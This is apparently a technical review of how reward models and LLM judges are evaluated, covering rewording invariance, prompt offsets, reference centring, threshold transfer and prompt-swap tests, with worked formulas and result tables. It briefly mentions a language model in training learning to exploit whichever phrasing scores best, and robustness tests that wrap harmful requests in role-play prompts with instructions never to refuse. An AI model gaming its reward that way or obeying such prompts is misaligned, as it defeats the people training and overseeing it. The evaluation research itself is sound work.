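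The result was between 0.95 and 0.99 for all seven reward models tested. At 0.95, rewording the prompt typically moves a score by about 0.22 standard deviations (the square root of 0.05), and at 0.99 by about 0.10.

Differences in the models tested can't fully explain the contrast with reWordBench, because both studies include Skywork-8B and URM. Skywork-8B has a reliability of 0.95 in the other study but falls 16 points under paraphrase in reWordBench. URM has a reliability of 0.97 and falls about 12 points.

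A reworded prompt is the same for both responses, so much of its effect may be a prompt offset, which can't change their order. In reWordBench, a language model paraphrases each response separately, as well as the prompt. The changes it makes to one response aren't made to the other, and they may also affect how good each response is.

The measures differ too, and a reliability of 0.95 leaves more room for changed rankings than it seems to. About 45 percent of the variance in Skywork-8B's scores on this dataset lies between prompts, which leaves 55 percent among responses to the same prompt. Suppose that 5 of those 55 points come from wording, and that rewording a prompt moves each response's score independently. The gap between two responses under one wording would then have a correlation of $\rho=50/55\approx0.91$ with the gap under another. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the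 share of pairs that change order is

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}\approx 0.14$$

So up to about 14 percent of the rankings could change under these assumptions. If rewording moves both responses by the same amount, none would. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, since a reworded prompt is likely to move both scores partly in the same direction. (Within-prompt accuracy would fall by less than the share of changed rankings, because some of the changes would correct mistakes.)

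The two studies also use different response pairs, and reWordBench includes many edits that aren't paraphrases. The high reliability is good evidence that these models are robust to ordinary rewordings of a question, but it doesn't show whether they are robust to rewordings of the answer. The latter matters more in training, where a language model can learn to use whichever phrasing scores best.

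### Rewording compared with exact repeats

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* compares variance over rewordings with variance over exact repeats for three LLM judges that grade travel plans for groups of two to eight people. It uses 60 plans of low, medium or high quality, each with 55 variants that keep the itinerary and change only the presentation, such as the order in which the plan discusses the travellers. Each judge also scored each original plan five times, and the temperature was zero throughout.

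For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the variance over rewordings was 1.10 and the variance over repeats was 0.42, for a ratio of about 2.6. But the ratio alone can mislead, as the results for high-quality plans with eight travellers show:

| Judge | Variance over repeats | Variance over rewordings | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2.4 | 0.27 |
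| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.49 | 1.22 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00 | 1.46 | infinite | 1.46 |

Each reworded plan has only one score, so the variance over rewordings includes the judge's ordinary noise. Subtracting the variance over repeats gives an estimate of the part due to wording. By this estimate, wording affects DeepSeek's scores nearly three times as much as Qwen's, although the two ratios are almost the same. These figures are rough because each row covers only five plans.

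Gemini gave the same plan the same score every time, so it would pass a test of repeated scoring, but its scores for rewordings of one plan had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. In one case with three travellers, discussing the travellers in a different order raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

The effect of wording isn't always larger than the noise. For medium-quality plans with five travellers, DeepSeek's scores varied less over rewordings (1.46) than over repeats (1.77), so these results give no evidence that wording mattered there. Scores for low-quality plans also varied little in most cases with three or more travellers. The paper suggests this is because the scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

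The effect of more detailed grading instructions depended on their form. With Gemini as the judge and eight travellers, the variance over rewordings was 1.57 for a single overall score, 0.82 when the judge scored fixed dimensions with fixed weights, and 2.22 with a checklist of yes-or-no items. A checklist item has no middle value, so a small change in how the judge reads a plan can turn a pass into a fail. The lower variance with fixed dimensions is an improvement only if the scores of good and bad plans stay as far apart as before, because squeezing all the scores together would also lower the variance.

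### Who certifies that the meaning stayed the same?

Every result so far depends on the rewordings preserving the original meaning. If a "paraphrase" turns a request for two examples into a request for three, a good scorer should change its score, but the check would count that change as an error. Several methods can reduce this problem, but none eliminates it.

The safest method is to use an edit that can't alter the content, such as adding quotation marks. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* extends this idea to longer texts by first extracting a structured record of each plan's places, times, prices and unmet needs. Simple rules then rearrange the material, or a language model rewrites it while keeping to the record. The paper assumes that a human grader would give all the variants the same score. This is plausible for the facts, but the record can't show whether one order is easier to follow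 than another.

Freer rewriting needs a different safeguard. For their paraphrases, Wu and colleagues told the language model to keep the meaning exactly the same, and checked a small number by hand. For texts translated into Spanish and back, or turned into speech and transcribed, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between numerical representations of the old and new text. The results can be loose. In one of their examples, the answer "Dolphin and shark" came back from transcription as "Dolphin in Shark". A similarity threshold limits the size of an edit, but a very small edit can make a true claim false, as the earlier example of "this river basin" and "all river basins" showed.

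Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee equal meaning, so some of the drop in accuracy under paraphrase may be legitimate. An unfaithful paraphrase of the better response could make it the worse one. This is less of a concern for swapping in lookalike letters or exchanging answer formats, where the content plainly stays the same and accuracy still falls. The safety edits do change the prompt, wrapping a harmful request in a long role-play with instructions never to refuse. Wu and colleagues claim only that a refusal should still rank above a harmful answer. One generative model's accuracy fell from 91 to 8 percent under one of these prompts.

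An LLM judge can also check whether each rewording is faithful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a 24-billion-parameter judge, which classified 90 percent of their 1,407 paraphrases as preserving the task. Leaving out the other 10 percent changed the average shift in score by at most 0.016 standard deviations, so they don't explain the result.

The high reliability is harder to interpret for the rejected paraphrases. Suppose that they are scattered at random and that each moves the score by $d$ standard deviations, while the accepted ones don't move it at all. The rejected paraphrases would then add $0.1\times0.9\times d^2$ to the variance over rewordings. A reliability of 0.95 limits this variance to 0.05, so $d$ can be at most about 0.75, and a reliability of 0.99 limits $d$ to about 0.33. Perhaps the judge was too strict and most of the rejected paraphrases left the task unchanged. But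 if they did change it, the reward models largely failed to detect the change, and the high reliability would partly reflect that failure. Someone would have to read the rejected paraphrases to find out.

Using an LLM to judge whether a rewording preserves a request is also awkward, because its verdicts can depend on wording. If it tends to accept rewordings that look like the original, the test will be easier than it should be. Human readers would avoid some of this bias, but they may disagree about whether a change of tone or emphasis alters a request.

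Missing paraphrases can also make a test easier. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski dropped 50 of their 519 prompts because they had no valid paraphrase for them. Their filter rejected any rewording that repeated the original or had fewer than five words, and allowed one more attempt. The dropped prompts had a median length of 113 words, against 40 for the others, and half were conversations with several turns. The reliability figures are therefore weaker evidence about long prompts and conversations, where there is more wording to vary.

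### Passing without reading the prompt

A scorer that gives every response a 7 passes the invariance check. The reliability formula excludes this case because the total variance is zero, which makes the ratio undefined. But a scorer that counts the words in the response and ignores the prompt gets a reliability of 1 when only the prompt changes.

Wu and colleagues report both accuracy on the edited pairs and the drop from accuracy on the originals. Models can rank differently on the two measures. Under paraphrase, QRM's accuracy fell 10 points, from 75 to 65 percent, while that of a smaller model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, fell 14 points, from 90 to 76 percent. QRM looks more robust because its drop was smaller, but the smaller model was still more accurate on the paraphrased pairs.

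## Comparability of scores between prompts

A reward model can rank the answers to each question correctly and still score a bad answer to one question above a good answer to another. Repeated scoring and rewording can't reveal this because both tests only compare scores for a single question.

### Why training on pairs leaves the offsets open

As mentioned earlier, a prompt offset doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. To see why, let $c(x)$ be the offset, so that the score becomes $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

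$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

This is true of every possible training pair, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. For the same reason, $r$ and $r'$ have the same within-prompt accuracy.

A trained model's offsets aren't necessarily random, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns to give complete explanations high scores under one prompt, it will probably do so under others too. Prompts that tend to get complete explanations will then have higher average scores, as they should. But this is a side effect of how the network generalises, and the loss doesn't correct an offset that is wrong.

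Regression on ratings does correct it. For one prompt with $n$ responses, let $h_j$ be the annotator's rating of response $j$, $r_j$ its score and $e_j=r_j-h_j$ the error. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The part with $e_j-\bar e$ measures errors in the differences between responses, and adding an offset $c$ to the prompt's scores does not change it. The part with $\bar r-\bar h$ compares the prompt's mean score with its mean rating. The offset changes this part to $(\bar r+c-\bar h)^2$, which is smallest when $c$ makes the two means equal.

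Here is a small invented example, with one good and one bad answer to each of two prompts:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt B | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a reward model scores a good and a bad answer to prompt A at 5 and 4, and a good and a bad answer to prompt B at 2 and 1. Within-prompt accuracy is 100 percent, but no single threshold separates the good answers from the bad ones. A threshold of 3, for example, accepts A's bad answer and rejects B's good one. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 for each pair, and it would be the same if B's scores were 5 and 4, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose also that annotators rated both good answers 4 and both bad answers 3. The squared error is then 1 for each answer to A and 4 for each answer to B, so regression on these ratings would push A's scores down by 1 and B's up by 2.

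The ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well scores separate good responses from bad ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The example has four such comparisons, and only B's good answer scores lower than the bad answer it is compared with, which is A's, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

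If each of $P$ prompts has one good and one bad answer, $P$ of the $P^2$ comparisons between a good and a bad answer are within a prompt. That is half of the comparisons for two prompts, but only 1% for 100 prompts. A reward model that ranks the two answers correctly within each of 100 prompts, but whose scores have large per-prompt offsets unrelated to quality, would therefore get a ROC-AUC of only about 0.505.

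Whether this matters depends on the use. The table below extends a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski:

| Use of the scores | Effect of prompt offsets |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Training that subtracts the mean score of the prompt's own responses | None |
| Comparing language models by mean score on the same prompts | None |
| Comparing language models by mean score on different prompts | Can change the ranking |
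| Keeping the highest-scoring part of a pool of prompts | Can change which responses stay |
| Accepting every response above a fixed threshold | Can change which responses pass |

Five language models were ranked by their reward model scores on different prompts, using twenty assignments of prompts to models. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty cases. Score offsets between prompts may not be the main cause, though, since subtracting each prompt's average score didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a large LLM judge.

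### A test based on user feedback

Peng and colleagues trained the reward model WildReward on chatbot conversations, using absolute labels to try to make its scores comparable between prompts. To test it, they took 5,000 conversations it had not trained on and labelled each response as positive or negative based on the user's next message. They then balanced the two groups, and two of the authors checked about a thousand examples, discarding those where a negative message reflected personal taste rather than a bad response. Each of the remaining 948 responses answers a different prompt, so the ROC-AUC only compares responses to different prompts.

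WildReward had a clearly higher ROC-AUC than several conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues credit ordinal regression, which trains all scores towards the same four levels. That is plausible given the argument above, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordinal regression. WildReward also learned from the same kind of conversation as the test set, with labels from nearly the same pipeline, while the other models learned from different data about different preferences. Its higher ROC-AUC could therefore come from the similarity between its training labels and the test labels.

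A scorer can also do well on this test by recognizing which prompts usually get good responses. Suppose that half of the conversations are trivia questions, where 80 percent of the responses are good, and half are coding tasks, where 20 percent are. A scorer that gives every trivia answer a 1 and every coding answer a 0, without reading any of them, has a ROC-AUC of 0.80. It would be of some use for filtering a mixed pool but useless for choosing between two programs. A high ROC-AUC across prompts should therefore be reported alongside within-prompt accuracy.

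(WildReward's scores do carry information within prompts. On the benchmark RM-Bench, Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two responses' scores into a stated confidence, which differed from the actual accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average. The figure for another reward model, ArmoRM, was 8.81. An offset cancels in such a gap, so this result has no bearing on comparability across prompts.)

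Because the ROC-AUC needs external labels, it measures more than stability. A scorer that gave every response a 7 would get 0.5, the same as guessing. But the ROC-AUC only measures agreement with those labels, and they reflect user satisfaction, which isn't the same as quality. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may thank a chatbot for a wrong answer. Users also complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues looked for such complaints in the training data and corrected about 572 of roughly 186,000 labels. Without this correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent.

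Some of the labels also reflect an LLM's judgment of the response rather than the user's. Most follow-up messages express no opinion, and only about 1 percent are explicitly positive. When a message was unclear, the instructions for labelling the training data allowed the language model to look at the response and mark a good one as positive and a poor one as a rejection.

In an independent test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to many prompts, ranked them by each reward model's score, and compared human ratings (on a scale from 0 to 4) of the top 30 percent. WildReward's selection had a mean rating of 3.24. The selections of six other reward models, three of them trained on pairs, had means between 3.20 and 3.33. Any advantage WildReward has on user feedback didn't carry over to these ratings.

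### How much of the variation lies between prompts

In the data for that experiment, as in most collections of prompts, scores differ both from prompt to prompt and among the responses to one prompt. If the prompts' average scores have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the responses to one prompt vary around their average with variance $\sigma_e^2$, the between-prompt share is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

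It is about 0.9 for the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1 in the example above. The usual estimate subtracts the differences between prompt averages that would arise by chance, so it can be slightly negative when those are the only differences.

The table gives the shares for the six main reward models in the study, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and for human helpfulness ratings of the same responses:

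| Scorer | Trained on | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Skywork-V2 | Pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-8B | Pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Tulu-3 | Pairs | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| URM | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DPA | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 |

On HelpSteer2, the human ratings show no sign that some prompts have better answers than others, yet a third to two thirds of the variation in the models' scores is between prompts. This difference could reflect a large amount of spurious offset, but several complications make this uncertain.

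One possible explanation for the difference between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 is how the annotators worked. They rated the responses to a prompt independently in HelpSteer and in sequence in HelpSteer2. An annotator who has just read a terrible answer may rate the next one more generously, which would pull the prompt's average towards the middle. Consistent with this, the ratings of the two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt are slightly negatively correlated (−0.08 in the training data). But the raters and the sources of the responses also differ between the datasets, and these explanations can't be separated using the study's data.

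Rating errors also lower the human share on HelpSteer. Just one annotator rated each response, and that annotator's errors add variation within prompts. Correcting for plausible amounts of error raises the human share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, and the upper end of that range overlaps with the models' shares.

The share also doesn't measure whether an offset is good or bad. Adding an arbitrary $c(x)$ can give it any value from 0 up to nearly 1 without changing any within-prompt ranking. Applying one increasing function to all scores can also change the share while leaving every selection the same. Much of the clustering remains when the same generic instruction replaces every prompt, so part of it doesn't come from the prompt. That part presumably arises because answers to one question resemble each other in topic and style.

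Some more direct evidence of unwarranted offsets comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who divided the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a longer and a shorter half. All seventeen scorers they checked gave lower scores on average to responses under the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference. For ten scorers, the gap was clearly larger than in the human ratings. A threshold on these scores would therefore be somewhat stricter on people who write long questions.

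### Subtracting a prompt's average score

If offsets distort comparisons across prompts, the obvious repair is to estimate each prompt's offset and remove it. Reference centring does this with $m$ separate responses $z_1,\dots,z_m$ to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{centred}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m r(x,z_j)$$

The order of the responses to each prompt stays the same, and a constant added to all scores under the prompt disappears.

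Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They used twelve reference responses per prompt from two small language models and kept the highest-scoring 30 percent of the rated responses, or 454. Random selection would give a mean helpfulness of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73.

| Reward model | Mean with raw scores | Mean after centring | Change | Share of selection replaced |
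|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-8B | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3 | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.07 | 23% |

Centring made every selection worse. Skywork-V2 lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection, and DPA lost about a seventh. The responses that centring added to the selections had mean ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, while those it removed had mean ratings of 3.15 to 3.31.

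This happened because some prompts have better answers than others. The four scores in the earlier example, 5, 4, 2 and 1, could all be correct if prompt A is so easy that even its worse answer is decent, and prompt B is so hard that even its better answer is poor. The two best responses are then both from A. Centring turns the scores into 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so keeping the top two responses keeps the better one from each prompt, and a response worth 2 replaces one worth 4. We can't determine from the scores alone which of the two explanations is correct.

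A simple model shows when centring should help. Let a prompt's average score be $q_x+b_x$, where $q_x$ is the real average quality of its responses and $b_x$ is a spurious offset. Raw scores are then wrong by $b_x$. If the references are about as good as the responses being compared, centred scores are wrong by $-q_x$, because centring removes both the real and the spurious differences between prompts. So centring makes scores more comparable between prompts if $b_x$ varies more than $q_x$, and less comparable if it varies less.

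On HelpSteer, $q_x$ varies considerably, and the reward model scores reflect some of that variation. To check this without using the same responses twice, the study compared the mean score of half of a prompt's responses with the mean human rating of the other half. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.31, but even the human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38. After centring, the selection included 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated answers.

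I would expect centring to do better on HelpSteer2, where the human ratings contain almost no prompt-level differences to lose.

HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so the study subtracted the other response's score from each score. The rank correlation with human ratings rose slightly for four of the six models, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell for all six, by 0.01 to 0.24. A single score is a noisy baseline, and a mediocre response can be selected because the other response is terrible.

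The harm on HelpSteer, which uses human ratings, also appears with other measures of quality. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, centring lowered the share of selected responses that followed their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. All six candidate responses passed the strict check for 218 of the 541 prompts, and all six failed for 54. So for half of the prompts, the only useful information is about the prompt, and centring removes it. On summaries of news articles, measured by how much of the key content they covered, five of the six models did worse and ArmoRM was practically unchanged.

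Centred scores also depend on which model writes the references, since they measure how much better a response is than what that model would have written. Replacing six references from one language model with six from another changed the loss for Skywork-8B from 0.35 to 0.25. Milder versions of the repair didn't help much either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used held-out data to choose what fraction of the reference mean to subtract, the chosen fraction was zero in all but one case. Several formulas that combined scores with reference means also showed no clear gain over raw scores.

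They also measured how much each selection could have improved without changing the rankings within prompts. Taking the right number of top-ranked responses from each prompt would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points, and perfect rankings within prompts would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. This suggests that comparisons between prompts are the bigger problem for filtering. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the calculation uses the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, so some of the larger gain may come from lucky ratings that no scorer could predict.

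### Why subtraction can still suit reinforcement learning

Filtering chooses among prompts as well as responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because the prompt is given and the language model can only change what it writes. In the basic policy-gradient method, the expected contribution of an offset to the update is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,c(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0$$

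where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$, and the last sum is always 1. With a finite number of samples the offset still adds noise, unless the algorithm subtracts it. This holds for real differences in quality between prompts as much as for spurious ones, so subtracting both costs nothing here.

That helps to reconcile the centring results with *Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, that method learns an offset for the prompt template during RLHF and subtracts it before optimising the language model. It aims to improve the training signal, which is a different outcome from the quality of a set filtered across prompts. A developer who uses one reward model for both jobs may want to centre its scores for training but not for filtering.

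### Training with correct, shuffled and missing prompt means

If raw prompt averages are useful, a reward model should get better at filtering when it learns them from ratings. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. All versions learned the differences between the responses to a prompt. One version also learned each prompt's correct mean rating, another learned mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and another had no target for the mean. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs. The table shows the results on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping 30 percent of the responses:

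| Parameters | Target for the prompt mean | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean helpfulness of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the models without a target for the mean had the best within-prompt accuracy, but the models with the correct targets selected the best responses. Choosing by within-prompt accuracy would therefore have led a developer to the wrong model for filtering. At the larger size, correct targets gained about 0.12 points over no target (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.16), and the gain appeared in all five runs. Random selection gives 2.85 on these prompts, so 0.12 is roughly a quarter of the larger model's gain over random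 selection.

A related experiment used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and included ordinary Bradley–Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the regression model had a mean rating of 3.222, against 3.042 for Bradley–Terry. Within prompts, the two hardly differed, with accuracies of 68.1 and 66.8 percent and a difference of 0.016 points in mean rating when each picked the best of four responses. Both methods used the same training pairs, unlike in the comparison between WildReward and its rivals, although each had its own tuned settings. The experiment is good evidence that regression on ratings makes scores more comparable across prompts. Bradley–Terry still selected much better responses than chance, which fits the earlier point that its offsets are unconstrained but not random.

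Prompt means from HelpSteer2 help even though the human between-prompt share there is about zero. A share of zero means only that the rating of one response doesn't help predict the rating of the other. The average of the two ratings still varies from pair to pair, and a model can learn from that variation what good responses look like.

In the experiment on pairs, correct means also improved within-prompt accuracy compared with shuffled or missing means, so the benefit didn't come only from offsets. Centring the scores supports this reading, since in a retrained set of models it reduced the advantage over shuffled means from 0.103 to 0.030 points but didn't reduce the advantage over missing means. The study detected no difference in a preliminary comparison of language models fine-tuned on raw and centred selections.

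### Carrying a threshold to another dataset

For each of the six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also set a fixed threshold that accepted 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. In the other half, these thresholds accepted 26 to 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, five of the six accepted 46 to 60 percent, and the threshold for Skywork-8B accepted about 32 percent.

For someone who planned to review a fixed number of responses a day, this would be a failure. It isn't necessarily a failure of the scores, since a threshold on quality should accept more responses from a better dataset. The accepted HelpSteer2 responses had mean ratings between 3.19 and 3.39, about the same as the 3.17 to 3.38 on the data where the thresholds came from. (The two datasets had different raters, so these averages are only roughly comparable.)

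The increase in bad responses that were accepted is more worrying. With DPA, the share of accepted responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4 to 8.0 percent in one of the two tests, and with Tulu-3 from 0.4 to 6.7 percent. For the other four models, it stayed within five percentage points of the original rate. That can still be several times the original rate, so anyone who relies on a threshold needs labelled examples from the new data to check it.

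### Good agreement across prompts, poor choices within them

A scorer can also have the opposite problem to the one in the worked example, tracking differences between prompts better than differences between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this problem when GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the scores and the labels reduced the correlation to 0.27.

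About 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. These shares determine how much each kind of agreement contributes to the overall correlation:

$$r_{\text{all}}=\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

The weights are about 0.77 between prompts and 0.22 within prompts. With $r_{\text{within}}=0.27$, agreement within prompts contributes 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the judge could not tell which response to a prompt was better, the overall correlation would still be about 0.41, and if it judged these differences perfectly, the correlation would rise only to about 0.63.

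Landesberg measured the practical consequence with the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{judge's choice}-\text{random choice}}{\text{best choice}-\text{random choice}}$$

The judge recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain, measured by the average label of the chosen response, and picked the best of the four responses for 31.6 percent of the prompts. Ties were a large part of the problem, because the judge used only about twenty different scores and gave the same score to two thirds of the response pairs. In a separate test with pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. But under a strict budget with four responses, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

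On a sample of 500 prompts, five other judges all had a higher correlation across the whole set than within prompts. The gap hurt some judges more than others. GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.87 across the set and 0.70 within prompts and recovered 69.4 percent of the possible gain, while Gemini-2.5-flash had 0.47 and 0.27 and recovered 23.8 percent.

Landesberg treats the agreement between prompts as a distraction because it doesn't help to choose the best of four responses. But it is useful for filtering a pool, and reference centring destroyed it in HelpSteer. The GPT-5 judge might therefore be a better filter than its recovery rate suggests, though Landesberg didn't test this. Its value as a filter would also depend on the labels, which are scores that came with the dataset and stand in for true quality. If the labels have spurious offsets of their own, some of the agreement between prompts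 could be a shared bias.

The choice of responses affects these figures too. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. WildReward's test results may be higher for a similar reason, since the test excluded conversations with neutral feedback, leaving the clearer cases.

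A common way to bring a judge closer to human labels is to recalibrate its scores with one increasing curve. This can't solve either problem, because such a curve never moves a lower score above a higher one. It can't correct a wrong choice within a prompt or lift prompt B's good answer above prompt A's bad one. In Landesberg's tests, recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

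## Sensitivity to a change of prompt

A scorer that only counts words passes the rewording test, but the prompt swap catches it. The swap takes a response $y$ written for prompt $x$, scores it again under a prompt $x'$ that it doesn't answer, and computes the swap penalty

$$r(x,y)-r(x',y)$$

The penalty should be positive, but the word counter's penalty is always zero. The test assumes that the response is a bad answer to the new prompt, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

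### Contrast Instructions

Shen and colleagues built their Contrast Instructions benchmark from four datasets in which people had ranked responses, covering question answering, translation, news summarisation and tweet paraphrasing. To find instructions that look alike but call for different answers, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They kept pairs of instructions with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The upper limit is there to exclude pairs that mean the same thing.

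One pair of prompts asks for the primary colours, first in subtractive colour models and then in additive ones. The answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first prompt, and red, green and blue for the second.

Each of the $N$ items has two instructions, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and the responses that people preferred for them, $y^A$ and $y^B$. Response consistency keeps the instruction and changes the response:

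$$C_{\text{res}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[r(x_i^A,y_i^A)>r(x_i^A,y_i^B)\big]$$

Instruction consistency keeps the response and changes the instruction, so it is a prompt swap:

$$C_{\text{ins}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[r(x_i^A,y_i^A)>r(x_i^B,y_i^A)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs, starting from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. These are the averages over the four datasets:

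| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model per dataset | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| One 7B model for all datasets | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| Humans | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures are a majority vote of three of the paper's authors on 100 items.

A result near 50 percent means something different in each column. The word counter scores the longer response higher under both instructions, so it gets about half of the response comparisons right. It would get 0 percent for instruction consistency, because it gives a response the same score under both instructions and the formula requires a strict inequality. The 49.4 percent therefore shows that the 7B models' scores change with the instruction, but in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one.

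The humans disagreed with the benchmark on almost a fifth of the items, and some items are doubtful. In one pair, both tweets report that EJ Manuel is the first quarterback picked in a draft, and the paraphrase of one could almost serve as a paraphrase of the other. Embedding similarity can't distinguish this pair from the one about colours. A perfect scorer might therefore score well below 100 percent.

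### Swapping in both directions

Shen and colleagues expected the models to do worse on instruction consistency, since training on pairs teaches them to compare responses and never instructions. There is also a problem with the measure itself. As the previous section showed, this kind of training doesn't determine the prompt offset, and an offset can decide the outcome of a swap. Here is an invented example in which response a answers prompt A and response b answers prompt B:

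| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 4 | 5 |

The scorer ranks the right response first under both prompts. But response a scores higher under the wrong prompt (4) than under its own (3), so it fails the swap. Adding 2 to both scores under prompt A raises them to 5 and 3. Each response then scores higher under its own prompt, although no ranking has changed. In general, an offset $c(x)$ changes the swap penalty by $c(x)-c(x')$.

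The double difference avoids this problem by using all four scores:

$$D=\big[r(A,a)-r(A,b)\big]-\big[r(B,a)-r(B,b)\big]$$

In the example, $D=(3-1)-(4-5)=3$. Adding 2 to both scores under prompt A gives $(5-3)-(4-5)$, which is still 3. A bonus that a response gets under both prompts, for example for its length, also cancels. If a score is just the sum of a prompt term and a response term, $D$ is exactly zero. A nonzero $D$ therefore means that the score depends on the combination of prompt and response, and a positive $D$ means that the matching combinations score higher in total than the mismatched ones.

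The terms can also be rearranged:

$$D=\big[r(A,a)-r(B,a)\big]+\big[r(B,b)-r(A,b)\big]$$

The double difference is the sum of the two swap penalties, which are $-1$ and $4$ in the example. An offset can make both penalties positive if and only if this sum is positive. The double difference therefore shows which failures an offset could explain.

A positive $D$ doesn't guarantee correct rankings. Suppose the scorer in the example gives response b 3 extra points because it is long. Response b's scores become 4 and 8, and $D$ is still 3, but response b now outscores response a under prompt A. The double difference is the cleaner test of whether a scorer uses the prompt and the response together, but within-prompt accuracy is still needed to check whether it ranks responses well.

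### Swaps with recent reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran prompt swaps on the 1,038 responses in the HelpSteer2 validation set. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same set. They then repeated the test with the four most similar prompts, and with three prompts that Qwen3-8B had written to ask for something else on a related task. The penalties in this table are in standard deviations of the original scores:

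| Reward model | Own prompt beats all four random ones | Penalty, random prompts | Penalty, most similar prompts | Penalty, related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 99% | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 3.31 | 2.55 |
| Tulu-3 | 88% | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM | 99% | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
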